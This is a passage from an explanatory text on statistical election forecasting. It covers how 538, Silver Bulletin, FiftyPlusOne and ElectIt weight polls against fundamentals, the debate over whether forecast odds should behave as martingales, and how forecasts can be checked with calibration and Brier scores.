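The published numbers allow a rough check on how much the width of the uncertainty mattered. 538 gave Biden a 14% chance of winning the popular vote by ten points or more, and Silver gave him 1.4%. Under a normal curve, these imply standard deviations of about 6.9 and 4.8 points. Both forecasts imply that Biden needed to win the popular vote by about two points for an even chance in the Electoral College. If Silver had kept the same expected margin but used 538's wider uncertainty, Biden's chance would have risen only from 28% to about 34%. Most of the gap between Silver's 28% and 538's 53% therefore came from the weight on the fundamentals.

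538's assumptions didn't justify giving the polls a weight as low as 15%, although Gelman's explanation could in principle account for a low weight too, since a forecaster who expects large swings should rely less on the polls. In August 538 published the details of its last Biden forecast for Pennsylvania, from 21 July. Trump led by 3.9 points in the polls there, and the fundamentals favoured Biden by one point. Given the uncertainty that Morris had assigned to each, the polls should have had 74% of the weight, for a forecast of Trump +2.6. The model's actual forecast was Trump +0.3, which implies a weight of only about 27%.

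Applying the 74% to the national figures gives a popular-vote forecast of Trump +0.5. Even with 538's wide uncertainty, Biden would then have had about a 35% chance of winning. Silver was therefore right about the weighting, though this does not settle who was right about the swings.

### The odd forecast for Wisconsin

Silver also found that 538's full forecast for Wisconsin could not be a weighted average of its polls and fundamentals. 538 had Trump ahead by 2.7 points in the polls and Biden ahead by 0.2 in the fundamentals, but its full forecast had Biden ahead by 1.3.

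A commenter on Gelman's blog suggested how this could happen. The model might have taken the national margin mostly from the fundamentals, but each state's position relative to the country mostly from the polls. By Silver's figures, Wisconsin was 3.1 points more Republican than the country in the fundamentals but only 0.8 points more in the polls. If the model used 1.3 points, close to the polling figure, and subtracted that from a national forecast of Biden +2.6, its Wisconsin forecast would be Biden +1.3.

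Another commenter compared all the states and found that the forecasts fitted this pattern well, coming close to a blend of 80% polls and 20% fundamentals, plus about 2.5 points for Biden in every state. Such a blend is defensible for states because Lock and Gelman had found that early polls are more useful for comparing states than for predicting the national vote. The problem was therefore the extra 2.5 points, and the Wisconsin forecast did not prove a coding error.

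538 traced this to how the model simulated changes in the polls, which were supposed to pull the forecast slightly towards the fundamentals. The model had to estimate correlated changes for three parties in 56 places at once, with little data about how the polls would move, and it copied the pattern of correlations in the fundamentals forecast. This pulled its estimates towards the fundamentals more than Morris intended. The problem had not shown up in tests on past elections, or in early June, when the polls and the fundamentals were closer together.

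### Whether the forecast had to move towards the polls

Slate wrote that 538's forecast would become less favourable to Biden as election day approached and the fundamentals lost weight. Gelman replied that this would happen only if the polls stayed where they were. The full forecast had Biden finishing 4.5 points better than in the polls, which implied that the polls would move towards him or were understating his support. If the polls had moved towards him as predicted, giving the fundamentals less weight would have made little difference.

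Slate's claim is an easy mistake to make, because tables of how odds change over time, including several in earlier sections, usually hold the polling lead constant. A forecaster who combines polls with fundamentals may expect the lead to change.

Biden withdrew on 21 July, so the election never tested either forecast of his chances. Silver had written three days earlier that the true figure was probably below 28%, partly because Biden might drop out. In reply to a reader, Gelman explained that such models predict the parties' vote shares and would continue with new polls if a party changed its candidate. He suggested keeping the old polls, adding an error term for the unknown effect of the new candidate, and no longer treating the Democrat as an incumbent.

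538 suspended its forecast and relaunched it on 23 August. Nate Silver accused the site of waiting until Kamala Harris was doing better, according to Mediaite's *Nate Silver Accuses FiveThirtyEight of Playing Politics With Election Model*. However, the model did have a fault that needed fixing.

### How 538 changed the model

The new version ran the polls and the fundamentals as separate forecasts, then drew some simulations from each. With a standard deviation of nine points for the fundamentals, the share drawn from the polls rose from 65% at 200 days to 98.5% on election day. The previous section's formula gives similar weights if s is 0.5 and the polls have no shared error:

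| Days left | 538's weight on the polls | Formula with no shared error | Formula with a shared error of four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 69 | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| 0 | 98.5% | 100% | 84% |

538 simulated polling errors but didn't account for them when weighting polls against fundamentals, so its final forecast relied almost entirely on polls. If the polls and the fundamentals are five points apart on election day, ignoring the error that polls share when setting the weights moves the forecast by about 0.7 points.

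Mixing simulations also leaves more uncertainty than combining the two forecasts into one estimate. In the Pennsylvania example, the standard deviations were about nine points for the polls and 15 for the fundamentals. Combining the two by precision gives a standard deviation of 7.7 points, while drawing 74% of the simulations from the polls and 26% from the fundamentals gives about 11. 538 acknowledged this drawback but accepted it because readers could now see exactly how much the fundamentals counted. Mixing also made a forecast outside the range of both inputs, like Wisconsin's, less likely.

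### The midterm forecasts of 2026

Midterm forecasters have to cover 435 House districts, most of which never have a public poll. They estimate the national mood, largely from the generic ballot, then work out how each district differs from the country. Midterms have no national conventions to allow for, but the president's party typically loses ground before the vote.

Silver's midterm model, now called FLIPR, comes in three versions. Lite uses polls, Classic adds fundamentals such as incumbency and fundraising, and Deluxe adds ratings from expert handicappers. Silver Bulletin predicts the national House vote from presidential approval, the previous House result, polarization and whether the election is a midterm. In early August this prediction was a Democratic win of about 8.5 points, while the snapshot of the race at that time was closer to seven. Classic and Deluxe moved the snapshot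 slightly towards 8.5, by an amount that shrinks to almost nothing by election day. Lite used the snapshot unchanged and widened the uncertainty.

By election day, Silver's presidential model relies almost entirely on polls, but FLIPR blends polls and district-level fundamentals more evenly because many districts have few polls or none.

For 2026, Silver also separated drift from election-day error, two things that earlier midterm models had combined. Drift is smaller when polarization is high, and it falls to zero by the time of the vote. When he refit the model, Silver found that the national picture now settles earlier than it used to. As with the 2020 index, uncertainty is larger when many voters are undecided or when the polls and fundamentals disagree.

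FiftyPlusOne, the site that Morris launched after FiveThirtyEight, includes an expected swing even in its polls-only forecast. In the midterms from 1998 to 2022, the party out of power gained an average of 1.7 points between 30 July and the vote. If the Democrats led the generic ballot by five points on that date, the forecast would therefore be a Democratic win by 6.7. Morris puts the margin of error at about four points. If that is a 95% margin, s is about 0.2, less than half the value that fits 538's 2024 weights. The model adds further drift for each race to allow for events such as a candidate dropping out.

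Morris set the overall uncertainty by rerunning the model on every election since 2006, using only what forecasters could have known each week. This produced about 100,000 errors in individual seats. The model splits them into national, regional and local parts, each of which grows with the square root of the days left. It uses a t-distribution with only about ten degrees of freedom, because the errors come from about ten elections.

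The weight given to each kind of evidence also changes with time. On election day the typical House forecast is about half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% expert ratings. Four months earlier, the fundamentals have the most weight. A poll loses about 3% of its weight a day early in the campaign and 14% a day in the last two weeks, so its weight halves in about 23 days at first and in less than five at the end. Discounting old polls faster near the end makes sense even if opinion is no more volatile then, because new polls arrive more often and reduce the need for old ones.

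The two sites produced similar odds despite these differences. FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a 55% chance of winning the Senate on 3 August, according to *Democrats strongly favored to take the House, Senate tilts Democratic* (2026). FLIPR gave them 56.8% three weeks later, according to Newsweek's *Nate Silver Outlines Which Races Could Decide Control of Senate* (2026).

The Economist's *Our prediction model for America's midterm elections* (Segger, 2026) put the chance of a Democratic House at 19 in 20 (95%) on 29 April, 188 days before the vote. FiftyPlusOne put it at 85% in August. With s at 0.2 and a shared error of three points, a 95% chance that far ahead requires the Democrats' expected margin to be almost seven points above the one they need for a majority. With s at 0.5, it has to be more than 12 points above. Odds that high in April therefore suggest that The Economist's model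 allowed for little drift.

### What ElectIt separates

Gary King, whose work with Gelman in the 1990s set out the puzzle of variable polls and predictable results, took a different approach in 2026. Ebanks, Katz and King, in *ElectIt*, publish three forecasts, each of which builds on the one before:

1. The post-nomination forecast uses only information from before the campaign, such as past results, incumbency, the candidates' records and the usual midterm penalty. It uses no polls.
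2. The second forecast adds the generic ballot.
3. The third adds all available district and state polls.

The model first simulates the election many times without polls. The second forecast then gives more weight to the simulations that agree better with the generic ballot. Simulations that disagree with the polls count for less as the election approaches. Suppose the Democrats lead by eight points in the polls, and drift and polling error together have a standard deviation of four points. Under a normal curve, a simulation in which they win by two points gets about 37% as much weight as one in which they win by six. Closer to the election, when the standard deviation has fallen to three, it gets only about 17% as much.

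The post-nomination forecast does not depend on the time left in this way. Its uncertainty already covers everything that might happen during the campaign, so a reader can use it as a fixed baseline. Any change in the second forecast's odds must come from the generic ballot or the time left. Differences between the second and third forecasts show what the local polls add. For example, a scandal in one district should affect only the third.

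A version of the forecast without polls would have been useful in July 2024, when many people read 538's 53% chance of a Biden win as good news about his polling. It would have made it obvious that the good news came from the fundamentals. 538 did display separate polling and fundamentals forecasts, which is how Silver discovered the problem.

How much each source seems to matter depends on the order in which forecasters add them. In the earlier example, a candidate leads the polls by three points with 100 days left, but the fundamentals predict a one-point defeat. The candidate's chance of winning is 42% from the fundamentals alone, 73% from the polls alone and 61% from both. Ebanks and colleagues start with the fundamentals, so the polls would appear to raise the chance by 19 percentage points, to 61%, while FLIPR starts with the polls, so the fundamentals would appear to lower it by 12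 points, also to 61%.

ElectIt also lets readers set the typical error of the final polling average and the polling drift, using either the pace of the current year or the history of midterms for the drift. Readers can then see how much the odds depend on assumptions that forecasters usually make for them.

### Where forecasters still differ

Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give fundamentals, such as the economy and the president's popularity, just before the vote. Silver phases out his national prediction from fundamentals because, he argues, late polls already reflect them. He also argues that forecasts from fundamentals alone have done little better than guessing. The argument for keeping fundamentals is that polls can all err in the same direction, and fundamentals are one of the few outside checks. This argument is stronger for House districts, where fundamentals include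 how the district voted last time, than for the national vote, where there are few past elections to learn from.

The forecasts also differ on whether to include an expected shift in the polls. FiftyPlusOne includes a swing against the president's party, a real pattern but one estimated from only seven midterms. FLIPR Lite leaves the swing out so that readers can see what the polls alone imply. In 2026 the swing was at least in the right direction, since the Democrats gained in the polls between the summer and November.

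Forecasters also choose whether to estimate drift separately or measure the total error of past forecasts at each distance from the election. Silver estimates drift separately, so he can lower the estimate as politics becomes more polarized. If polarization doesn't reduce drift as he expects, his forecast will be overconfident months before the vote. Morris measures total error, which includes error from sources nobody thought to model, but his method assumes that future campaigns will be about as unpredictable as those since 2006.

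Temporary movements in the polls raise a similar problem. FLIPR updates an old poll of a race by only part of the change in the generic ballot since the poll was taken, because Silver found that a partial correction worked better. FiftyPlusOne applies the whole change. In presidential years, forecasters face a similar choice about how large a convention bounce to subtract. If a forecaster subtracts 3.5 points when the true bounce is 1.8, the 1.7-point error can change a candidate's chance of winning a close race by about 14 percentage points when the standard deviation is five points. Bounces have been small since 2004, so an adjustment based on older conventions could easily make a forecast less accurate than no adjustment would.

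Experts who rate races tend to react slowly to the national mood. FiftyPlusOne found that House and Senate races rated toss-ups 180 days before a midterm ended up about five points in favour of the party out of power. Its model corrects for this, and the correction shrinks to zero by election day. Silver Bulletin removes the experts' view of the national mood and uses the ratings only to compare races. In early August the unadjusted ratings implied a national Democratic lead of about two points, while the polls and fundamentals pointed to seven.

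## How a forecast probability should move during a campaign

Forecasters revise their odds throughout a campaign, and large revisions make readers question the earlier odds. In 2016 FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton an 81% chance of winning at the end of June, 54% in late July, 85% in mid-October and 71% on election day. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former hedge-fund manager who wrote *The Black Swan*, argued that that year's forecasts had moved far more than sound forecasts should. Probability theory limits how much odds should move on average over many campaigns, so the odds from a single campaign rarely prove that a forecaster has moved them too much.

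### Why the next change should be unpredictable

A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value, given what is known now, equals its present value. A sound win probability should be one. To prove this, let X be 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if they lose, so that the expected value of X is the win probability. Write E[X | today] for the expected value of X given everything the forecaster knows today. Then:

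odds next month = E[X | next month]

E[odds next month | today] = E[E[X | next month] | today] = E[X | today] = odds today

The second line uses the tower property. Under this rule, today's probability of a win equals the average of the probabilities a forecaster would give after each thing they might learn by next month, weighted by how likely each case is.

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning the day before a debate. A good performance would raise the chance to 75%, and a bad one would lower it to 45%. If the forecaster thinks these are equally likely, 60% is right. But if the candidate has a two-thirds chance of doing well, tomorrow's forecast will average 65%, so today's forecast should already be 65%.

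Polls can move in a predictable direction during a campaign. Gelman and colleagues use the 1988 campaign as an example in their 2020 article on election forecasts. In July of that year, a well-informed forecaster could expect the polls to move towards George Bush, so a reasonable forecast should already have allowed for that shift.

In the mean-reversion model, suppose a candidate leads by three points with 100 days left, but the fundamentals point to a one-point defeat and the polls close half the gap to the fundamentals every 50 days. The lead should fall to one point after 50 days and to zero by the election. If it does, the candidate's chance of winning should stay at 50% throughout, because the forecaster expected the decline from the start. If the lead is still three points after 50 days, the candidate has done better than expected, and the chance of winning should rise to 59%.

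Suppose a candidate leads by three points, the shared polling error is four points, and the lead follows a random walk with a daily drift of 0.3 points. The snapshot, or the chance of winning if the vote were today, is 77%. With 100 days left, the forecast is 73%. The polling lead is as likely to grow as to shrink, but losing three points would hurt the candidate's odds more than gaining three would help. The snapshot is therefore not a martingale, and anyone who reads it as a forecast should expect it to fall from 77% to 73%, its average over all the leads the candidate might have on the eve of the vote.

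### Taleb's argument

Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, treats a win probability as the price of a bet. The idea comes from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that anyone who states a probability should be willing to bet either way at that price. A forecaster who gives Clinton a 70% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if she wins. Traders call such a ticket a binary option.

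A forecaster whose odds moved predictably would lose money to anyone who noticed the pattern. If the price always fell back to 55 cents after reaching 85, a trader could sell tickets at 85 cents, buy them back at 55, and keep 30 cents on each, whoever won the election. This is an arbitrage, a set of trades that can make money with no risk of losing any.

Taleb's next premise is that great uncertainty should keep the price near 50 cents, which is consistent with the formula for the win probability. A candidate three points ahead with 100 days left has a 73% chance of winning if daily drift is 0.3 points, but only a 54% chance if it is three points, because the margin could easily move by 30 points. Taleb adds that greater uncertainty should make the odds steadier, so that even large changes in the polls hardly affect them.

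The last premise is that the 2016 forecasts did not behave this way. Taleb complains that some forecasters gave Donald Trump a chance of between 0.1% and 3%, and that forecasts swung from 48% to 15% while the people making them talked about uncertainty.

To calculate what the odds should be, Taleb needs a model of the vote share, and an ordinary random walk could carry a share below 0% or above 100%. He therefore lets a hidden quantity, X, move freely and converts it into a vote share, Y, using an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. Over a short time:

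change in X = σ²X × time elapsed + σ × random step

The random step's variance equals the time elapsed, and σ (sigma) sets the volatility. The first term pushes X away from zero. Without it, a candidate above 50% would lose support on average, because the flattening curve shrinks gains more than losses. The first term exactly cancels this effect, so the vote share is a martingale.

Taleb then derives the chance that Y will end above 50%. Written with Φ, the normal-curve function from earlier sections, the formula is:

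win probability = Φ(z / √(1 − e^(−2σ²T)))

Here T is the time left, and z is the number for which Φ(z) is the current vote share. For a share of 53%, z is 0.075.

If the change in vote share between now and the election has a standard deviation of three points, a candidate on 53% has an 84% chance of winning. If the standard deviation is ten points, the chance is 62%. The simpler formula, with no polling error, gives the same two figures, so keeping the vote share between 0 and 100% makes almost no difference in a realistic campaign.

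If a candidate's expected vote share is 53%, their chance of winning falls to 53%, rather than 50%, only when uncertainty is enormous. In that extreme case nearly everyone votes for the same candidate, so the expected share can be 53% only if this candidate has a 53% chance of being the one they choose.

### Clayton's reply

Clayton (2019) replied in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* that Taleb's special process was unnecessary. The two-line proof works for any model of opinion, as long as the forecaster updates the odds by the rules of conditional probability. Arbitrage is then impossible too, unless the forecaster gives some chance to an impossible event or no chance to a possible one. A trader with a better model could still make money on average. In an article for Nautilus, Clayton compared this to playing in a casino that offers the wrong odds, which is profitable but still risky.

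Clayton also showed that more volatility need not make the odds steadier. Suppose a race starts as a tie, opinion follows a random walk with a daily step of s, there are h days to go, and the polls have no error. Halfway through, the margin has a standard deviation of s√(h/2), and so does the drift still to come. The win probability at that point is:

Φ(margin / (s√(h/2)))

The margin divided by its standard deviation follows a standard normal distribution, whatever the value of s. Applying Φ to this ratio gives the forecast probability halfway through the campaign, which is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however volatile opinion is.

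Suppose the campaign lasts 200 days. If s is 0.3, the margin after 100 days has a standard deviation of three points, and a candidate who leads by three points then has an 84% chance of winning. If s is 0.03, a lead of 0.3 points gives the same chance. In both cases, the favourite has a better than 84% chance at the halfway point in about a third of campaigns.

The probabilist David Aldous had already described this pattern in sport, calling it the "halftime price principle" in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (2013). Across matches between equally good teams, the betting price of a home win at half-time should be spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100.

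In *All roads lead to quantitative finance*, Taleb and Madeka (2019) accept the halfway result but call it misleading. They argue that a trader knows today's polls and cares only about future volatility, and that as this volatility grows, the price moves towards 50 cents whatever the polls show. Madeka had independently reached results similar to Taleb's.

Taleb is right that, for any given polling lead, more volatility brings the odds closer to 50%. But more volatility also produces larger polling leads, and in Clayton's example the two effects cancel, so Taleb's claim that more volatility makes the odds steadier does not follow.

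Clayton points out that the odds would be steadier if the forecaster always expected more volatility ahead than there had been so far. Suppose the real daily drift is 0.3 points but the forecaster assumes one point. With 100 days left and no polling error, a candidate three points ahead gets a 62% chance instead of 84%. The odds stay nearer to 50% for most of the campaign. But candidates who are ahead will win more often than the forecaster says, so their odds will tend to rise as the election approaches, which gives traders another predictable movement to exploit.

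A forecaster can have good reasons to expect more volatility than the polls have shown. In the Nautilus article, Clayton says that a forecaster who has seen only mild changes may be unprepared for something like the letter that FBI director James Comey sent to Congress late in the 2016 campaign. Clayton thinks Taleb could have made this criticism but didn't. The criticism concerns the size of s and the shape of the tails, not arbitrage.

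Gelman has some sympathy with Taleb's advice to keep the odds steady until shortly before the vote. He writes in *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* (2023), a post on his blog, that following this advice would mean hardly moving the vote-share forecast either, because small changes in expected vote share cause large changes in the odds. He thinks that is probably right, but the initial forecast could be badly wrong. The forecaster would have to start with a lot of uncertainty, and it is hard to say how much is reasonable.

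### What polling error does to the odds

Clayton's halfway result assumes that forecasters know the margin exactly, but Clayton also criticizes Taleb for not making clear whether Y means actual support or support in the polls. The distinction affects how much the odds should move, because actual votes decide the election and forecasters see only polls, which cannot reveal the error they all share.

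Suppose a race starts as a tie, drift over the whole campaign has a standard deviation of three points, and the shared polling error has a standard deviation of four. On the eve of the vote, the polling lead will be within three points either way in about two thirds of campaigns. A three-point lead gives a win probability of Φ(3/4), or 77%, so in those campaigns each candidate's final win probability is between 23% and 77%. Only about 9% of campaigns end with a favourite at 90% or above. With no polling error, the final probabilities would always be 0% or 100%.

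The odds halfway through the campaign are also less spread out. The polling lead has a standard deviation of 2.1 points at that stage, and the remaining uncertainty, including polling error, has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Two thirds of campaigns therefore have halfway odds between 32% and 68%, compared with 16% to 84% in Clayton's example.

Polling error also stops the amount of drift from canceling out. If total drift is six points instead of three, polling leads are larger but the polling error is still four points, so the final odds vary more, falling between 7% and 93% in about two thirds of campaigns. More volatile opinion therefore makes the odds less steady, the opposite of what Taleb claimed.

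Taleb's intuition does hold for uncertainty that nobody can resolve before the vote, such as shared polling error or a possible shock in the last few days. Allowing for more of either keeps a forecaster's odds closer to 50% and makes them move less.

### How much movement to expect

The martingale property also fixes the average amount of movement over a whole campaign. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in the odds and adding up the squares. Write p₀ for the odds today and p₁ for the odds tomorrow. Since p₁ equals p₀ on average, the expected square of the change is:

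E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

The same holds for each later day. Adding up all the days, including the final jump to 1 or 0 when the result comes in, cancels everything except the last and first terms:

expected total = E[X²] − p₀²

X is always 0 or 1, so X² is the same as X, and its expected value is p₀. The expected total is therefore:

p₀ − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀)

For a race that starts at 50%, this is 0.25. For one that starts at 80%, it is 0.16.

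Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to 100% or 0%. The squared changes, 0.0625 and 0.25, add up to 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to 0% and the total is 0.0625. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

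The same rule applies between any two dates in a campaign, so movement should on average equal the fall in p(1 − p) between them. A forecaster whose odds keep changing should therefore usually be getting more certain of the winner.

In a race that starts at 50%, drift and polling error determine how much of the 0.25 should come before the vote:

| Total drift (points) | Polling error (points) | Range of final odds in about two thirds of campaigns | Expected movement before the vote | Expected movement when the result comes in |
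|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 35–65% | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 4 | 23–77% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 4 | 7–93% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0% or 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

If a total variance of 0.06 is spread evenly over 100 days, the probability typically changes by about 2.4 percentage points in a day and 11 in three weeks. A fall from 48% to 15% in three weeks would then be about three standard deviations, which is rare. If total drift were six points, the same fall would be about two standard deviations. Whether a jump is too big therefore depends on how volatile the forecaster thinks opinion is.

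Traders can use the same principle. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) forecasts how much a betting price will move in the next hour partly from p(1 − p) and the time left until the result. If uncertainty fell at a steady rate, a price of 50 cents with 100 hours to go would typically move by five cents in the next hour. In an election, though, much of the uncertainty remains until officials count the votes.

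### Why one campaign can't settle it

The rule gives an average, and individual campaigns vary a lot around it. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement is needed to reject a forecast with 95% confidence. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the simplest argument gives a cutoff of 5, which is 20 times the expected total of 0.25. If movement exceeded 5 more than 5% of the time, the average would be above 0.25. More careful proofs lower the cutoff to 2.07, and simulations suggest the true figure is about 1.31, still more than five times the average.

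A single set of odds can never fail the test for moving too little. Augenblick and Rabin recommend collecting enough forecasts for the total movement to reach at least 3, so that the results are reliable. If each race starts at 50%, that takes about 12 elections, or 48 years of US presidential campaigns.

Researchers found enough data in other fields to test whether forecasts move by the right amount. In a study of more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, the forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. An algorithm's live odds for baseball games moved slightly too little. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very short-term changes. People can clearly overreact to news, but these results provide little evidence about any particular election model.

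Passing the test doesn't make a forecast useful either. A forecast that stays at 50% every day until the result is known has a total movement of exactly 0.25, as the rule requires, but it gives readers no information about which candidate is more likely to win.

Taleb and Madeka's trading argument relies on the same sum of squares. Their trader sells tickets when the odds are above their starting point and buys when they are below, in proportion to the gap. If the trader always holds 2 × (p₀ − p) tickets, where a negative number means tickets sold, the profit is:

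total movement − (X − p₀)²

In a race that starts at 50%, the last term is always 0.25, so the trader makes money whenever total movement is above 0.25. In the comments on *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, Clayton objected that this is an arbitrage only if the trader knows in advance that the odds will move that much. If the forecast is sound, total movement averages 0.25, so the trader breaks even in the long run.

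Clayton also simulated a set of odds from Taleb's own model and got a total of about 0.89, which he called not at all atypical. That overstates how common such a total is, because the average can't exceed 0.25 for any sound forecast, so at most 28% of campaigns can reach 0.89. But the example shows that a sound forecast can move several times more than average.

### FiveThirtyEight's odds in 2016

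According to Clayton, FiveThirtyEight's odds for Clinton ranged from 55% to 85% over the final five months before the 2016 election. Taleb and Madeka replied that they objected to abrupt changes over much shorter periods, not to a change of this size over five months. The two do score differently on the squared measure, since a single jump of 30 points adds 0.09 to the total, while 30 one-point steps in the same direction add only 0.003.

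Four published figures from the site's polls-only model show roughly how Clinton's chance of winning moved. It opened at 80.6% on 30 June, according to BroadwayWorld's *Clinton v Trump* (2016), and stood at 53.7% on 25 July. Shenk's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016) reported that Trump was down to 14.8% by mid-October, which left Clinton at about 85.2%. On election day she had 71.4%, according to *Nate Silver wasn't wrong*.

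The squared changes between these figures add up to 0.19, and Clinton's defeat adds another 0.51, for a total of 0.70. The expected total for a sound forecast that starts at 80.6% is 0.16, less than a quarter of that. However, most of the total came from the result itself, and a sound forecast could have a total that high up to 22% of the time.

More worryingly, the odds moved a lot before the vote without the forecast becoming more certain. At a probability of 71.4%, the remaining uncertainty was 0.20, up from 0.16 at the start.

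Another check is how often a sound forecast could make these swings. Suppose a sound forecast starts at 80.6%, so the favourite loses 19.4% of all campaigns. In campaigns where the forecast drops to 53.7%, the favourite loses 46.3% of the time. Those losses can't exceed 19.4% of all campaigns, so the forecast can drop that far in at most 19.4/46.3, or 42%, of them. The same reasoning gives at most a 63% chance of then climbing to 85.2%, and at most a 52% chance of falling from there to 71.4%. The chance of all three swings is therefore at most 14%.

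That is unusual but not damning. Each further round trip from 85% to 55% and back would have at most a 22% chance, and two would have less than a 5% chance. Critics of the 2016 forecast, including a commenter on Gelman's blog who described "large sinusoidal oscillations", saw a repeated wave in it. But these calculations are fair only if someone chooses the levels and dates beforehand, because picking the peaks and troughs afterwards will make almost any forecast look too volatile.

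The site's alternative model, polls-plus, adjusts for convention bounces. It gave Clinton about 74% at the end of June, 58.2% on 25 July and 81.7% in mid-October. The squares of these changes add up to 0.08, less than half the 0.17 for polls-only. Part of the polls-only swing in July was therefore probably a response to a convention bounce that forecasters had reason to expect and discount.

*Nassim Taleb vs. Nate Silver* (2020), an article by Edward Yu, argues that FiveThirtyEight's odds did not need to be a martingale because they were the odds for an election held that day. This would be a good defence of a now-cast, but FiveThirtyEight had a now-cast that was separate from its forecast.

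A poor forecast can still have steady odds. Sam Wang's Princeton forecast reached 95% for Clinton on 9 October (Wang, 2016, *Some secrets are not dirty*), barely moved in the last month, and was at 93% on election day. Odds of 95% should have a total movement of only about 0.05, but Clinton's defeat alone added 0.86. Wang's odds were steady because he allowed too little for shared polling error.

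### Where real forecasts fall short

Forecasters don't fully meet the martingale standard. In 2020 Gelman and colleagues wrote that they would not expect either The Economist's forecast or FiveThirtyEight's to meet it. FiveThirtyEight did not derive each day's odds by updating a single probability model, as a Bayesian method would. The Economist's method was largely Bayesian, but it left out possible changes in the fundamentals before November.

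This omission makes the favorite's odds start too high, so anyone who knows how the model works can expect them to fall. In the earlier example based on the 2020 race, Joe Biden's chance of winning, judged from the fundamentals in June, was 78% if they stayed as they were, but 71% after allowing for changes before November. If a forecaster published the 78% and updated it as new figures came in, it would fall to 71% on average, even though the economy was as likely to improve as to get worse.

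News causes a similar problem. Gelman pointed out in the 2020 blog discussion that a major event does not change a polls-based forecast until new polls reflect it. For a few days after a scandal or a bad debate, readers may be able to predict which way the odds will move. A forecaster could fix this by estimating the effect of the news directly, but that would rely on judgement instead of polls.

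A forecast can also be consistent with its own assumptions and still move in ways that look predictable to people who don't share them. After the Democratic convention in August 2024, Silver Bulletin's model moved towards Trump because it adjusted Kamala Harris's polls down for an expected temporary bounce. Trump's odds in the model later fell back, leaving a hump that betting prices did not show. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) treats the hump as a sign of a defect in the model.

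The return alone doesn't prove that. If Silver expected a bounce to fade, polls that held steady should have raised Harris's odds. The weak point was the size of the bounce he expected. Someone who had noticed how small convention bounces had become could have predicted, and bet, that the model would move back towards her.

Betting prices are also an imperfect standard. Gelman and colleagues doubt that political markets are martingales, because few people trade in them and traders can overreact to polls or to each other. During the 2020 campaign, Biden's chance of winning was 50–60% in the markets and 70–90% in poll-based models. A forecaster who disagrees with the market by that much may be overconfident, or the market may be mispriced and worth betting against.

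## Checking forecasts made long before the vote

A candidate with a 70% chance of winning should lose three times in ten, so a single election result can't show whether 70% was the right probability. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, and those made months before the vote provide few separate tests.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If the president's party has won about half of past elections, someone who always gives it a 50% chance will be well calibrated without looking at a poll.

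The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and the score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster separates likely winners from likely losers.

Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite an 80% chance in each of five races, and four of the favourites win. Each win scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the loss scores 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. Giving all five favourites 100%, or all five 60%, would have scored 0.20. Giving them all 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

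If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster publishes p, the score will on average be:

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The (p − q)² part is the penalty for publishing the wrong probability. It is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters who want the best average score should publish what they believe. Even good forecasts rarely score near zero; for example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every favourite 70% will average 0.21.

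Even a perfect forecaster scores worse months before the vote, because more can still change. In the earlier example, a race starts as a tie, with three points of drift over the campaign and four points of shared polling error. A perfect forecaster would average a score of 0.25 at the start of such campaigns and 0.19 on the eve of the vote. Averaging each forecaster's whole record therefore favors a site that launched in September over one that launched in May. A fair comparison uses forecasts of the same races made on the same dates.

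### A hundred forecasts of one result

Forecasters publish new odds almost every day, so a single campaign can produce a hundred probabilities to grade. Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate 60% every day for 100 days and another gives 55%. The first will score better on all 100 days if the candidate wins and worse on all 100 if the candidate loses, so the 100 comparisons contain no more information than one. Real odds move during a campaign, which adds a little information, but every day's score still depends on the same result. The movement test in the last section uses the daily changes, but it too needs about a dozen elections.

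Even when elections are independent, it takes many of them to check a forecaster's odds. Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite a 70% chance in each of ten independent elections. The share of favourites who win has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. Anything from five to nine wins would be consistent with the forecasts, so ten elections can't show whether favourites given a 70% chance actually win 55% or 85% of the time. Reducing the standard error to five points would take 84 elections, or 336 years of US presidential contests.

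An election with many races on the same day looks like a way around this. The trouble is that the errors are correlated, as Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, show with a formula. Suppose a forecaster calls the winner in N states in each of T elections. Write σ² for the variance of a single call (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and ρ for the correlation between any two calls in the same election. Then:

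variance of the measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks only the part of the variance that contains N, just as adding polls to an average does not reduce the error they share. If the correlation ρ is 0.2, the 51 results from one presidential election (50 states and Washington, D.C.) provide less information than five independent results would. A million counties or precincts with the same correlation would provide only about as much as five.

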